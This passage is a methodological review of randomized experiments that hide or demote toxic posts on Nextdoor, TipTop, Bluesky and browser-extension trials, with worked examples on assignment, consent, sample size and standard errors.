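The relative fall was larger in the Nextdoor experiment, but almost all of a treated member's feed stayed the same, because only about one in 1,750 posts that control members viewed was offensive by Nextdoor's cut-off. The filter removed about one offensive post for every 1,800 posts a Nextdoor member viewed, whereas a treated person in the 2022 trial who used all three platforms lost roughly 19 posts and comments a day. Views of offensive posts also varied widely between Nextdoor members, with a standard deviation more than five times the average. A minority of members accounted for most of these views, and many others had few for the filter to remove.

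The two relative falls are also in different quantities, since the 73% is a fall in an average score, which depends partly on the mild posts that stay in the feed, while the 95% is a fall in the number of posts above a cut-off. Grüning and Katsaros found no significant effect of the filter on the average toxicity of all the posts that members viewed, as one would expect when a filter removes one post in 1,750.

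The mental health trial is easier to compare with Nextdoor's because it also counted items above a cut-off. Toxic posts and comments made up 7.75% of what control users saw and 0.05% of what treated users saw. This relative fall of 99% is close to Nextdoor's 95%, but the absolute fall of 7.7 percentage points is roughly 140 times as large as the fall of about 0.05 points for posts on Nextdoor. Part of the gap comes from the cut-offs, since the trial's 0.33 catches many more posts than Nextdoor's 0.70. Nextdoor members also post under their real names to people who live nearby, which may keep them polite.

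Grüning and Katsaros describe Nextdoor's first trial, with a 12% fall in offensive content, as a weak treatment and its second, with a 95% fall, as a strong one. In absolute terms, however, offensive comments fell by about 0.09 percentage points in the first trial, from 0.65% to 0.57% of the comments viewed, while offensive posts fell by 0.05 points in the second. The second trial also filtered comments, and the offensive share of those fell by about 0.17 points, from 0.24% to 0.08%. The first trial defined "offensive" by members' reports and the second by Perspective's score, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the second treatment was stronger by a much smaller margin than the two percentages suggest.

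Both figures are needed. The relative fall shows how well the filter worked, and a low figure points to a fault such as the slow reporting in the first trial. The absolute fall shows how much the user's experience changed, which matters more when a trial finds no effect on behaviour. If users saw very little toxic content to begin with, removing 95% of it barely changes their feeds, and they may behave as before for that reason.

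### A control group that loses random posts

Hiding toxic posts also shortens the feed, breaks up some conversations and disrupts the platform's selection for the user. Any of these changes could affect people even if toxicity had no effect. Random hiding in the mental health trial helps separate these effects from the effect of toxicity. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues assigned 60% of participants to have toxic posts hidden and split the remaining 40% equally between two control groups, one that lost random posts and comments at a matching rate and one that lost nothing.

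Suppose that the platforms send each user 1,000 posts, of which 78 are toxic, and that the classifier makes no mistakes:

| | No hiding | Random hiding | Toxicity hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts hidden | 0 | 78 | 78 |
| Toxic posts among them | 0 | 6 | 78 |
| Posts left | 1,000 | 922 | 922 |
| Toxic posts left | 78 | 72 | 0 |
| Toxic share of what is left | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0% |

The toxicity-hiding and random-hiding groups lose the same number of posts, but only the toxicity-hiding group gets a less toxic feed. If shorter feeds or occasional page flickering changed people's answers, both groups should show the change, so a change in only the toxicity-hiding group would rule out those explanations. The exposure check confirmed that the design worked as intended, since toxic content made up 7.86% of what the random-hiding group saw and 7.63% of what the no-hiding group saw.

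Hiding content at random does not control for everything else that changes when toxic content is hidden. Toxic comments on Reddit may attract more replies than ordinary ones, in which case hiding them removes more of the surrounding conversation than hiding comments at random. Toxic posts may also come more often from certain friends or deal more often with certain subjects, and random hiding would leave more posts from those friends or on those subjects in the feed.

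Adding the random-hiding group also splits the control users into two smaller groups. The researchers had planned from the start to combine these groups for their main comparison, and they found no difference between them that would make this inappropriate. But they analysed only 664 people, with roughly 130 in each control group, and a comparison between groups of that size could easily miss a modest effect of hiding itself. Comparing the treated users directly with the random-hiding group avoids assuming there is no such effect, but leaves fewer people to compare.

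A trial that reorders posts could control for disruption with a group whose posts the program shuffles at random. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had no such group, and its control users kept the platform's own order. The closest substitute is the group whose program ranked posts by positive qualities alone, since that program moved them about as far as the one that also penalised toxicity. Comparing these two groups holds the amount of disruption roughly constant, but it does not isolate the effect of penalising toxicity, because the second program also subtracted the persuasion score.

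## Choosing the setting and assigning users at random

The choice between a platform-run trial, a browser extension and a feed on an open platform affects how many people take part and whether they know about the trial. It also limits which effects the researchers can observe.

### Trials run by the platform

A company can change the feed for anyone with an account, on phones as well as computers, so company-run trials are by far the largest. Each Nextdoor trial had 50,000 members per group. Kalra's TipTop trial had about 2 million treated users (1% of the platform's total) and about 6 million control users. Kalra then analysed only Hindi-language users who had viewed at least 200 posts in the baseline month, which left 63,041 treated and 168,773 control users.

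The company controls the ranking, and outside researchers can change it only as far as the company allows. TipTop would not single out toxic posts because it feared accusations of partisanship and of suppressing free speech. Kalra therefore had to replace the whole feed with random posts, which he calls "a blunt instrument for a precision job". Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, but Grüning and Katsaros kept control of the analysis and the decision to publish. Nextdoor reviewed the manuscript only for factual errors about the platform and for confidential information.

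Platform records cover only one platform and do not measure users' attitudes. Grüning and Katsaros acknowledge that filtering may have changed how members felt about their neighbours in ways their data did not capture. Kalra added surveys, which also asked about time spent on other apps. Few users answered the first survey, sent through WhatsApp, even though it offered a reward. Later telephone surveys had a response rate of about 40%.

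### Browser extensions

A browser extension works on several platforms at once and lets researchers survey the same people whose feeds they change, but recruiting those people is difficult. For the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 255,449 people started a screening survey. About 90,700 qualified, 17,000 installed the extension, and 9,700 kept it for at least a week. Stray and colleagues spent over $400,000 on recruitment, more than $40 per person in the final sample. They believe they nearly exhausted the American market research industry's supply of participants for a few weeks, so more money would not have brought people in much faster.

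Participants had to use the Chrome browser, and at least 30% of their social media use had to be on a computer. Smaller trials are easier to recruit for. Piccardi and colleagues describe a ten-day trial on X with 1,256 participants.

### Feeds on open platforms

Condom-Tibau and colleagues use the term "open-platform field experiment" for a trial that changes a working part of a platform whose design is open to outsiders. Their main example is Bluesky, a network similar to X, where independent programs called feed generators can select and rank posts. Users can subscribe to as many of these feeds as they like. A feed generator can draw on every public post on the network, whereas an extension can use only the few dozen posts the platform sends.

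To run a toxicity trial on Bluesky, researchers could build a feed and invite people to subscribe. When an account first requests the feed, their server would assign it at random to the treated or the control group. From then on, the server would send control users the posts in the usual order and treated users the same posts with the toxic ones at the bottom. Subscribers would read the feed in their normal app, including on their phones.

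The weakness of this design is that subscribers can switch to another feed at any time and see the toxic posts there. Researchers can control what users see more closely by offering their own version of the Bluesky app, which can also record scrolling and reading time. But they must replace Bluesky's branding, privacy policy and error reporting, and keep the app running for the whole trial.

Samples can also be very small. *Bonsai* (2025), a field study of a tool for building personalised Bluesky feeds, had 15 participants, who used it for a median of 11 days. *Paper Skygest* warns that Bluesky's users, or those of a particular feed, may differ from other people. The main toxicity trials have all used company access or extensions.

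### Which outcomes researchers can observe

| Outcome | Platform-run trial | Browser extension | Feed on an open platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and time spent | All devices, one platform | Computers only, several platforms | Loads of the researchers' feed; time only with a modified app |
| Posts viewed | All devices | Computers only | Posts sent to the user; actual views only with a modified app |
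| Posts written, likes and shares | All devices | Computers only | All devices, from public data |
| Attitudes and mental health | Only with a separate survey | Surveys, including questions placed in the feed | Only with a separate survey |
| Use of other apps | Only with a survey | Other sites the extension covers; the rest by survey | Only with a survey |

The gaps in this table can change what a result means. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the extension checked once a minute whether Facebook, X or Reddit was the active page. If a user switched from reading X on a laptop to reading it on a phone, the extension would record a fall in use, although the user had not left X. TipTop's records cover the phone but not the other apps on it, so only Kalra's surveys could show whether people who left TipTop went elsewhere.

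### Assigning people rather than posts or sessions

The toxicity trials assign each user to one group because they measure outcomes for each user. Suppose a trial instead chose at random whether to hid insults each time a user opened her feed. A pleasant feed on Monday might bring her back on Tuesday, but the extra visit would count towards whichever feed she got on Tuesday. Her answers to a questionnaire at the end would reflect both feeds.

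Assigning individual posts at random works for narrow questions, such as whether seeing a friend share a link makes a person share it too. It works less well for whole feeds, because moving one post down moves others up. *Paper Skygest* mentions such order effects as an obstacle to comparing feeds post by post.

Researchers can also assign larger groups. In a plan written before the TipTop trial, Kalra (2023), in *Algorithmic Drivers of Hate Speech on Social Media*, proposed assigning whole neighbourhoods of about 200 users, since treated users might affect the people around them. The price is precision. If each neighbourhood has m users and the outcomes of two neighbours have a correlation of ρ, the number of users a trial needs grows by a factor of

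1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Assigning users in clusters of 200 would require about three times as many people (a factor of 2.99) as assigning them individually, even if the correlation within clusters were only 0.01. Kalra eventually assigned individuals, reasoning that TipTop's users interact with posts and rarely with each other. Piccardi and colleagues point out that extension trials can't assign whole networks of connected people.

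### Keeping the groups fixed and separate

Users stay in the same group for the whole trial. TipTop chose its treated and control users at the start and excluded people who joined the platform later. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024) describes in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a public trial registration, how the browser extension itself assigned each user with a random number generator. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a changed feed, so moving users between groups partway through would mix the effects of the old and new feeds. Even a fixed assignment can cover more than one person, because an extension is tied to a browser rather than to a person. Stray and colleagues therefore asked participants whether they shared their computer.

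A control group also needs protection from the company's other tests, since large platforms run many at once. TipTop kept its control users out of these tests. If half of them had been in a test of a new video player that increased their time on the platform by 2%, the control average would have risen by 1%, and the random feed would have looked about one percentage point worse than it was. In an extension trial, the platform's tests should affect both groups equally, because the platform does not know who is in which group.

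### Enrolment triggered by a visit

Nextdoor enrolled members when they visited the site and assigned each one to a group at that moment. In the first trial, it enrolled members when they opened a thread containing a comment that the filter could hide. In the second, it enrolled members who visited any part of the site between 28 November and 2 December 2023. This excluded people who never visited, whose experience the filter could not have changed.

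Triggered enrolment produces a spike in activity on day 0, the day a member enrols, because members must be active to enrol. A member who usually visits one day in ten is certain to visit on day 0, so average activity jumps that day and drops back on day 1. Control members show the same spike, so comparing the two groups removes it. An analyst who looked only at treated members might mistake the drop for an effect of the filter.

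The trigger also affects who is in the sample. In a five-day enrolment window, someone who visits on half of all days has a 97% chance of being enrolled, compared with 41% for someone who visits one day in ten and 10% for someone who visits one day in fifty. Regular visitors therefore make up a larger share of the sample than of the membership. The first trial's trigger was narrower and probably selected even more active people. Participants in that trial averaged 23 sessions before enrolment, compared with 12 in the second trial.

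The comparison is fair as long as the same event enters members of both groups into the experiment. If treated members had entered when the filter hid a comment, and control members when they opened the site, the groups would have contained different kinds of people.

### How large to make the control group

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, each of the five ranking programs got one seventh of the users and the control group got two sevenths. The control group was larger because all five comparisons used it. The uncertainty of a comparison, expressed as a variance, is

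variance = SD² × (1 / treated users + 1 / control users),

where SD is the standard deviation of the outcome. Suppose that a trial has 7,000 users. Six equal groups of 1,167 would give each comparison a variance of 0.00171 × SD². Five treated groups of 1,000 and a control group of 2,000 give 0.00150 × SD², which is 12% lower. With k programs, the ideal control group is √k times as large as each treated group. For five programs that is 2.24 times, so doubling the control group comes close.

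The same split is less suitable for the main comparison that Stray and colleagues had planned, which pooled all five programs. In the example, that comparison has 5,000 treated users and 2,000 control users, and its standard error is 11% larger than with two groups of 3,500.

Because the five programs share a control group, chance changes in that group also affect all five estimates. If control users happened to grow more hostile to the other party for unrelated reasons, all five programs would seem to have reduced hostility. With these group sizes, the errors of any two comparisons have a correlation of one third. Stray and colleagues are encouraged that all five estimates point towards lower polarization, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from five separate trials.

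### Testing whether the groups match

Researchers usually check that the groups were alike at baseline. In the 2023 plan, Kalra proposes comparing the groups' averages on each characteristic with a t-test, then using all the characteristics together to predict who was treated. If assignment was random, the prediction should do no better than chance, which an F-test can check.

These tests can detect faults in the procedure, such as software that put too many new accounts in one group. Comparing group sizes is a simpler check. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge reports 9,709 users, so one would expect 2,774 in the control group and 1,387 with each program. TheControl group actually had 2,729, and each program had between 1,312 and 1,444. A chi-squared test on these counts gives p = 0.12, so chance could explain the differences. The counts leave out people who removed the extension within a week,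 but this shouldn't have unbalanced the groups, because nobody's feed changed in the first 14 days.

Some differences between the groups will appear even when random assignment works perfectly. With fifteen independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54%. In the second Nextdoor trial, control members wrote an average of 0.462 comments before enrolment and treated members 0.358. This gap is about two standard errors, and a few very prolific commenters can produce a gap that size even among 100,000 people. After enrolment, the averages were 0.467 and 0.354. Nearly all of the gap existed before enrolment, but someone who saw only the later figures might conclude that the filter had reduced commenting by 24%.

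Groups that pass these tests can still differ. At baseline in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, treated users had spent 14% less time on X than control users (p = 0.14) and 10% more on Facebook (p = 0.10). Neither difference is statistically significant, but both are large compared with the few percent that a changed feed might alter use by. Analysts can adjust for such gaps using each user's baseline.

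### How many users a trial needs

A 2% fall in visits would matter to a company, but it is hard to detect because people differ so much in how often they visit. For two groups of equal size, the number of users needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / difference)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. In Nextdoor's second trial, control members averaged 12.226 sessions after enrolment, with a standard deviation of 45.036, or 3.7 times the mean. A 2% fall is 0.2445 sessions, so

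n = 2 × 7.84 × (45.036 / 0.2445)² ≈ 532,000.

The trial would need over a million people in total. With Nextdoor's 50,000 per group, the smallest fall this comparison could detect with the same reliability is 6.5%. Grüning and Katsaros give the smallest reliably detectable effect as d = 0.02, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation. For an outcome with a standard deviation of 45 sessions, that is 0.9 sessions, or 7% of the mean.

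Baseline data greatly reduce the required sample size, because people who visited often before enrolment mostly continue to do so. The published test results imply that the change in a member's sessions had a standard deviation of about 18.2. With this figure in place of 45.036, detecting a 2% fall requires about 87,000 members per group, and the smallest fall detectable with 50,000 per group is 2.6%. Nextdoor's trial was therefore somewhat too small to detect a 2% fall reliably, even with baseline data.

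Extension trials are much further from that goal. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the program that demoted toxic posts had 1,400 users and the control group had 2,729. If visits varied as much as on Nextdoor, this comparison could detect a fall in visits only if it was about 14% or more, even with baseline data. Attitudes are easier to study with small samples because they vary less relative to their average. In the same trial, affective polarization averaged 40 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 35. Without baseline data, detecting a 2% change in polarization would take about 30,000 people per group, compared with 532,000 for visits.

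Researchers can calculate the minimum detectable effect before they recruit anyone, and it helps readers judge a result of "no effect". In the registration of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Beknazar-Yuzbashev expects 15,000 users at baseline but leaves the field for the minimum detectable effect blank.

### Consent

TipTop's users agreed to take part in random tests when they accepted the terms of service, but they did not know they were in this one. Kalra argues that this improves the evidence, because nobody chose to join and nobody behaved differently from knowing about the experiment. It also makes a trial with millions of users feasible. Companies routinely change feeds without asking anyone, so a trial may affect fewer people than an untested change would.

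Accepting terms of service is a weak form of consent, since users can refuse only by not using the platform. Kalra found that the random feed exposed some users to more toxicity without their knowing why. Among those who had seen the fewest toxic posts at baseline, users given the random feed saw about 13 in a month, compared with 10 in the control group. Outside review can also come too late to stop a trial. Yale University's ethics board approved the two Nextdoor studies in May 2023 and October 2024, months after Nextdoor had enrolled the members. By then the board could assess only how the researchers would use the data.

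Participants in extension trials give informed consent and can leave by removing the extension. These protections matter most when a treatment may do harm. In the X trial that Piccardi and colleagues describe, one group saw more posts with anti-democratic content and reported more negative emotions and greater polarization. Researchers usually withhold some details when they ask for consent, because people who know that a program is hiding insults may answer questions differently. The screening survey for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge told people that the researchers would "make small changes to which content you see", but did not mention toxicity or polarization.

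On an open platform, researchers can ask for consent when a user subscribes to their feed or installs their app. They still don't have consent from the people whose posts a program demotes or hides. In an example about misinformation, Condom-Tibau and colleagues suggest hiding participants' new posts from people outside the study, who have not consented. That would protect outsiders but make the platform less realistic for participants.

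Asking for consent also changes who is in the sample. Fewer than 4% of the people who started screening for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge ended up in the final sample, and 62% of that sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Experiments that rely on terms of service instead avoid this selection when they measure behaviour on the platform, but their evidence on attitudes still comes only from people who agree to answer a survey. Kalra's plan for TipTop, for example, included a separate consent form for the survey and a payment of 100 rupees.

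## Estimating the effect with one row per user

A regression with one row per user gives the intention-to-treat effect together with a measure of its uncertainty. In its simplest form it is

outcome = α + τ × treated + error,

where "treated" is 1 for users assigned to the changed feed and 0 for control users. The software picks the α and τ that make the squared errors as small as possible. With nothing else in the equation, α is the control group's average and τ is the difference between the two groups' averages, so the regression only repeats a subtraction. It becomes more useful when the analyst adds the same outcome at baseline:

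outcome = α + τ × treated + β × baseline + error.

In the row for Dana, the invented user, the outcome is 33 minutes a day, "treated" is 1 and the baseline is 31 minutes. Heavy users mostly remain heavy users, so the β term reduces the unexplained variation and makes the estimate of τ more precise.

Analysts can also adjust for other traits, such as age, gender or the week in which a user opened the account, though these usually help much less than the baseline outcome. All of them must date from before the treatment. For example, an analyst studying toxic sharing should not adjust for the number of posts each user viewed during the trial. If the changed feed leads people who enjoy insults to view fewer posts, treated users with many views will enjoy insults less, on average, than control users with many views. Comparing these two groups brings back the bias that random assignment removed.

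### Why millions of posts give false precision

The extension in the 2022 trial recorded over 11 million pieces of content seen by 742 users, or about 14,800 per user. The computer assigned users, not posts, to the two groups, and posts seen by the same user reflect that user's friends, tastes and habits. A regression with one row per post would wrongly treat each post as an independent observation.

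The formula for assigning whole neighbourhoods applies here too, with users in place of neighbourhoods and posts in place of residents. If two posts from the same user have a correlation of only 0.01, the true variance is

1 + (14,800 − 1) × 0.01 ≈ 149

times as large as the one calculated for independent posts. The reported standard error is then about 12 times too small. An analyst who relied on it would find a "significant" effect in about 87% of trials in which the treatment did nothing. Collecting more posts per user would hardly help. At that correlation, 742 users can never supply more information than about 74,000 independent posts, however long the trial lasts.

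The same caution applies to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where 9,386 users saw 196 million items. Using one row per post also changes what the regression estimates, because a user who sees 10,000 posts gets a hundred times as much weight as one who sees 100. Using one row per user gives every user equal weight.

### The robust standard error

Toxicity filters make outcomes vary less in one group than in the other, so analysts need a standard error that allows for this. Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, gives the usual formula, known as the sandwich estimator:

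variance = (X′X)⁻¹ X′ diag(e₁², …, eₙ²) X (X′X)⁻¹.

X is the table of explanatory variables, with one row per user, and e is each user's residual, the gap between the actual outcome and the regression's prediction. The conventional formula replaces the individual squared residuals with a single average, as if outcomes varied equally in both groups. For a regression with only the treatment indicator, a common version of the sandwich called HC2 reduces to

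variance = SD²(treated) / n(treated) + SD²(control) / n(control).

Views of offensive posts in Nextdoor's second trial show how it works. After enrolment they averaged 0.085 in the control group, with an SD of 0.474, and 0.004 in the treated group, with an SD of 0.08. Each group had 50,000 members, so

difference = 0.004 − 0.085 = −0.081

standard error = √(0.08² / 50,000 + 0.474² / 50,000) = 0.00215

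95% interval = −0.081 ± 1.96 × 0.00215 = −0.085 to −0.077.

If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. The difference is 38 standard errors from zero, so chance can't explain it. About 97% of the variance comes from the control group, because treated members had almost no offensive posts left to see.

As a percentage of the control average, the fall is between 94% and 96%. This calculation allows for the fact that if the control average was a little too high by chance, the absolute fall was too high as well, and the two errors largely cancel in the ratio. Simply dividing both ends of the interval by the control average of 0.085 ignores this and gives a range that is too wide, from 90% to 100%.

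### Equal and unequal groups

The conventional, or pooled, formula uses one SD for everybody. In large samples this amounts to dividing each group's variance by the size of the other group:

pooled variance ≈ SD²(treated) / n(control) + SD²(control) / n(treated).

When the groups are the same size, the swap makes no difference and the pooled and robust standard errors agree, but they can differ greatly when the sizes are unequal. The table keeps Nextdoor's SDs and the total of 100,000 members but changes how the members are split between the groups.

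| Treated | Control | Robust standard error | Pooled standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| 90,000 | 10,000 | 0.0047 | 0.0018 |
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0047 |

The pooled standard error is too small when the group with more variation is the smaller one, and too large when it is the larger one. TipTop's trial is a mild case of the pooled error being too large, with about 2.7 control users for every treated user in the analysis. Kalra reports that treated users viewed 5.0 fewer toxic posts in a month, with a robust standard error of 0.172. The published errors imply an SD of about 53 posts in the control group and 29 in the treated group. Treated users would be expected to vary less because a random feed gives everyone similar posts. The pooled formula would have given a standard error of about 0.222, 29% too large.

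### What baseline data buy

Suppose that an outcome has the same variance before and during the treatment, and that the two measurements have a correlation of ρ. An analyst can subtract some multiple b of each user's baseline before comparing the groups. Relative to ignoring the baseline, this multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by

1 + b² − 2bρ.

When the baseline is a covariate, the regression estimates its coefficient, b, from the data. Variance is lowest when b equals ρ, the correlation between baseline and outcome, and is then multiplied by 1 − ρ². Difference-in-differences, the change in the treated group minus the change in the control group, fixes b at 1 and multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ).

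| Correlation ρ | Baseline ignored | Baseline as covariate | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.96 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

When the correlation ρ between baseline and outcome is below 0.5, difference-in-differences is less precise than ignoring the baseline, because it subtracts a noisy number that predicts little. In large samples, the covariate method is never less precise than difference-in-differences, since the gap between their variance factors is (1 − ρ)², which can't be negative. The two methods are almost equally precise for outcomes as stable as visits to a platform.

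Subtracting the baseline increases the standard error for offensive posts on Nextdoor. The average fell from 0.082 to 0.004 in the treated group and from 0.087 to 0.085 in the control group, so the difference-in-differences is −0.076. Grüning and Katsaros tested this effect with an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which reports an F statistic. With two groups and two periods, the F for the interaction between group and time equals (effect / standard error)². The published F of 635.7 therefore implies a standard error of 0.076 / √635.7 = 0.0030, compared with 0.0021 without baseline data.

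Subtracting each user's baseline makes the estimate less precise, partly because views of offensive posts are hard to predict from earlier ones. The published figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.4 between the two, if it was the same in both groups. But most of the lost precision comes from the treated group. The filter left treated users with almost identical outcomes close to zero, and subtracting their very different baselines put the variation back. The effect here is so large that the extra error is harmless, but it could hide a smaller one.

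A baseline can also be noisier than the outcome. Advertisement views on Nextdoor had about twice as much variance before enrolment as afterwards. The standard error of the estimated effect on views was 1.26 with difference-in-differences and 1.21 with the post-enrolment averages alone, even though the implied correlation between baseline and outcome was about 0.7.

### The effect on Nextdoor sessions

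Sessions are much steadier. The control group went from an average of 12.044 before enrolment to 12.226 afterwards, and the treated group from 11.899 to 11.994. The difference-in-differences is

(11.994 − 11.899) − (12.226 − 12.044) = 0.095 − 0.182 = −0.087.

The interaction F is 0.57, so the standard error is 0.087 / √0.57 ≈ 0.115. The later averages alone give a difference of −0.232, with an error of 0.277. Treated members had made 0.145 fewer sessions than control members even before the trial, and the methods differ in how much of that gap they remove:

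| Method | Share of the baseline gap removed | Effect | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later averages only | None | −0.232 | 0.277 | −0.776 to 0.312 |
| Baseline as covariate | 95% | −0.094 | 0.115 | −0.318 to 0.131 |
| Difference-in-differences | 100% | −0.087 | 0.115 | −0.313 to 0.139 |

The covariate row is estimated from the published averages and standard deviations, which imply a correlation of about 0.91 between a member's sessions before and after enrolment.

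On Nextdoor, past sessions explain about 83% of the variation in later sessions. Few experiments gain this much from baseline data. Lin cites a review of eight social experiments in which background variables explained more than 30% of the variation only when the outcome was a standardised test score or a medical cost and the variables included an earlier measurement of that outcome.

### What "not significant" leaves out

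Grüning and Katsaros report no significant effect on sessions (p = 0.45), meaning that a difference this large would often arise by chance if the filter had no effect. To see how large a loss of visits the data can rule out, a company needs the confidence interval, which runs from −0.313 to 0.139 sessions, or from a fall of 2.6% to a rise of 1.1%. This is enough for a company that could accept a 3% loss, but a company worried about a 1% loss can't rule one out.

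The 2022 trial found no significant effect on time spent on Twitter either, but its interval ran from a 10% fall to a 7% rise, so it rules out far fewer possible effects than Nextdoor's non-significant result does.

Grüning and Katsaros support their null results with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. To save computing time, they calculated these on random subsamples of 1,000 members. For sessions in the second trial, the data fitted "no effect" about nine times better than an effect. But by the same method, "no effect" also fitted ten times better for views of offensive comments, which the full sample shows beyond doubt had fallen by 70%. A method that misses so large an effect can't show that smaller ones are absent, so the interval from all 100,000 members is much better evidence.

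### When users respond differently

The regressions so far use the same slope, β, for both groups, which is unrealistic with a toxicity filter. People who saw many toxic posts at baseline keep seeing many in the control group but see almost none in the treated group. The baseline therefore predicts the outcome well in the control group and poorly in the treated group.

Freedman (2008), in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*, showed that adjustment can then reduce precision and that the usual standard errors can mislead. Lin's answer is to let the slope differ between the groups:

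outcome = α + τ × treated + β × (baseline − mean) + δ × treated × (baseline − mean) + error.

The mean is the average baseline of all users in both groups. Subtracting it from each user's baseline makes τ the average effect. Otherwise, τ would be the effect on a user whose baseline was zero.

In an invented trial with 9,000 treated and 1,000 control users, each extra toxic post at baseline predicts 0.5 extra posts later in the control group but only 0.1 in the treated group. By chance, control users saw one more toxic post at baseline, an average of 10.9 against 9.9. The overall average is 10. Moving both groups to that average with their own slopes changes the estimated difference by

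0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46.

A regression with a single slope estimates that slope at about 0.14, because nine tenths of its data come from the treated group, and so it changes the difference by only 0.14. Most of the needed correction is in the control group, whose average is further from 10, and the single slope is far below that group's slope of 0.5. With equal groups, the correct adjustment would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30. The single slope would also be 0.30 because, as Lin points out, its errors in the two groups would cancel.

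Lin also simulated an experiment under conditions chosen to be bad for adjustment. With 750 of 1,000 people in one group, the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.093 without adjustment, 0.171 with a single slope and 0.081 with separate slopes. With equal groups, the standard deviation was 0.047 with either kind of adjustment and 0.053 without.

With one baseline variable and two groups, adjusting with a single slope can do worse than not adjusting only if more than three quarters of the users are in one group, or if the baseline is more closely related to the treatment effect than to the outcome. In Kalra's sample, 73% of users were in the control group, just under the first limit. The second condition is a possibility for toxicity filters, since they reduce exposure most for people who used to see the most toxic content. Separate slopes have almost no downside in a large trial, so there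 is little reason not to use them.

In trials with several programs, estimating a single slope from all the groups together can reduce precision, even when the groups are equal in size. When they estimate the effect of each program, Stray and colleagues avoid this by comparing it with the control group separately.

*A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) treats Lin's method as a special case of a broader approach that also allows non-linear predictions. But more flexible methods give analysts more choices, and someone who tries several models may be tempted to report the one with the most striking result. Lin therefore sees a good case for also presenting the plain difference in averages, and for putting it first.

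### Rare events, heavy users and zeros

A few users write far more than everyone else. In Nextdoor's second trial, control members wrote an average of 0.467 comments, with a standard deviation of 10.1. One member with 1,000 comments would raise the average of a group of 50,000 by 0.02, or 4%. The average is still a fair estimate, but its confidence interval may be unreliable, because robust standard errors tend to be too small when a few users have a large influence.

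Lin describes a check that suits this problem. The analyst assumes that the treatment had no effect, keeps every outcome as it is, and randomly reassigns the users to the two groups many thousands of times, computing a confidence interval each time. About 95% of these intervals should contain zero. If many fewer do, the formula understates the uncertainty for these data.

Analysts can also cap extreme values at a threshold such as the 99.9th percentile, so that any higher value is set equal to it. This discards some information about the heaviest users, who may write much of the toxic content, so analysts should report the capped and uncapped results together. They should choose the cap before seeing the results. Another option is to measure only whether a user wrote any toxic posts.

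The logarithm, often used to make data less skewed, is undefined at zero, and zeros are common in these trials. TipTop's control users shared an average of only 0.47 toxic posts in a month, so most of them probably shared none. Dropping the zeros would bring back bias, since the treatment may affect which users have a zero.

Adding 1 before taking the logarithm avoids taking the logarithm of zero, but it makes the estimate depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose that every control user spends 60 minutes a day on a platform, and that the treatment makes 2% of users quit and does not affect the rest. Average time falls by 2%. The average of log(1 + time) falls by 0.014 if the analyst measures time in hours, 0.082 in minutes and 0.164 in seconds. Analysts usually read these differences as percentages, which would give falls of about 1%, 8% and 16%.

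Dividing the difference in averages by the control average gives a percentage that does not depend on the unit of measurement. Poisson regression, a method for counts that accepts zeros, gives the same answer when treatment is the only variable, and it can also include baseline data. It assumes that the variance equals the average, but robust standard errors remain valid when that assumption fails.

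### Daily data and staggered starts

Some trials keep one row per user per day. In the 2022 trial, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimated

outcome = user effect + day effect + τ × hiding switched on + error.

The user effect absorbs everything constant about a person, and the day effect absorbs whatever happens to everyone on a given day of the study. If all users start together and none have missing days, τ is exactly the difference-in-differences of the user averages. The extra rows help show how an effect develops over time, but they add no new users. The 32,312 rows in the regression for time on Facebook come from 577 people over 56 days.

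The standard error has to reflect this. The user effect removes permanent differences between people but not a busy month at work or a fortnight's holiday, which affects many days in a row. Clustering by user deals with the problem by adding up each person's residuals, weighted by the explanatory variables, before squaring them:

variance = (X′X)⁻¹ (Σ Xᵢ′eᵢeᵢ′Xᵢ) (X′X)⁻¹,

where Xᵢ and eᵢ hold all the rows for user i. Ten quiet days by the same person then count as one quiet spell instead of ten separate observations.

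For their main results, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues instead use Driscoll-Kraay standard errors, which allow for correlation between users on the same day and across days, but rely on having many days of data. They report that the main results also hold with other ways of clustering the errors. Stray and colleagues use clustered errors for surveys and Driscoll-Kraay errors for daily behaviour, partly "to increase power", though a formula for the standard error can't add information to the data. The Driscoll-Kraay formula usually counts correlation over a limited number of days, so it may miss changes in habits that last for weeks. Errors clustered by user are the safer choice for the main results because these trials assign treatment by user.

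Different starting dates can also distort the estimate, because a simple regression may compare people who are just starting treatment with people already in it. Suppose hiding toxic posts reduces use by 1 minute a day in the first month of treatment and by 3 minutes in the second. If the late group starts as the early group enters its second month, the late group's use falls by 1 minute while the early group's falls by a further 2. The comparison then makes hiding toxic posts appear to increase use by 1 minute a day.

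Recruitment for the 2022 trial took about three weeks, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues counted days from each person's own start. As a check, they also ran a stacked regression, which gives every starting date its own set of day effects so that treated users are compared only with control users who started on the same date. Stray and colleagues used the same idea in their main analysis because their programs began at different times between early September and early October 2024.

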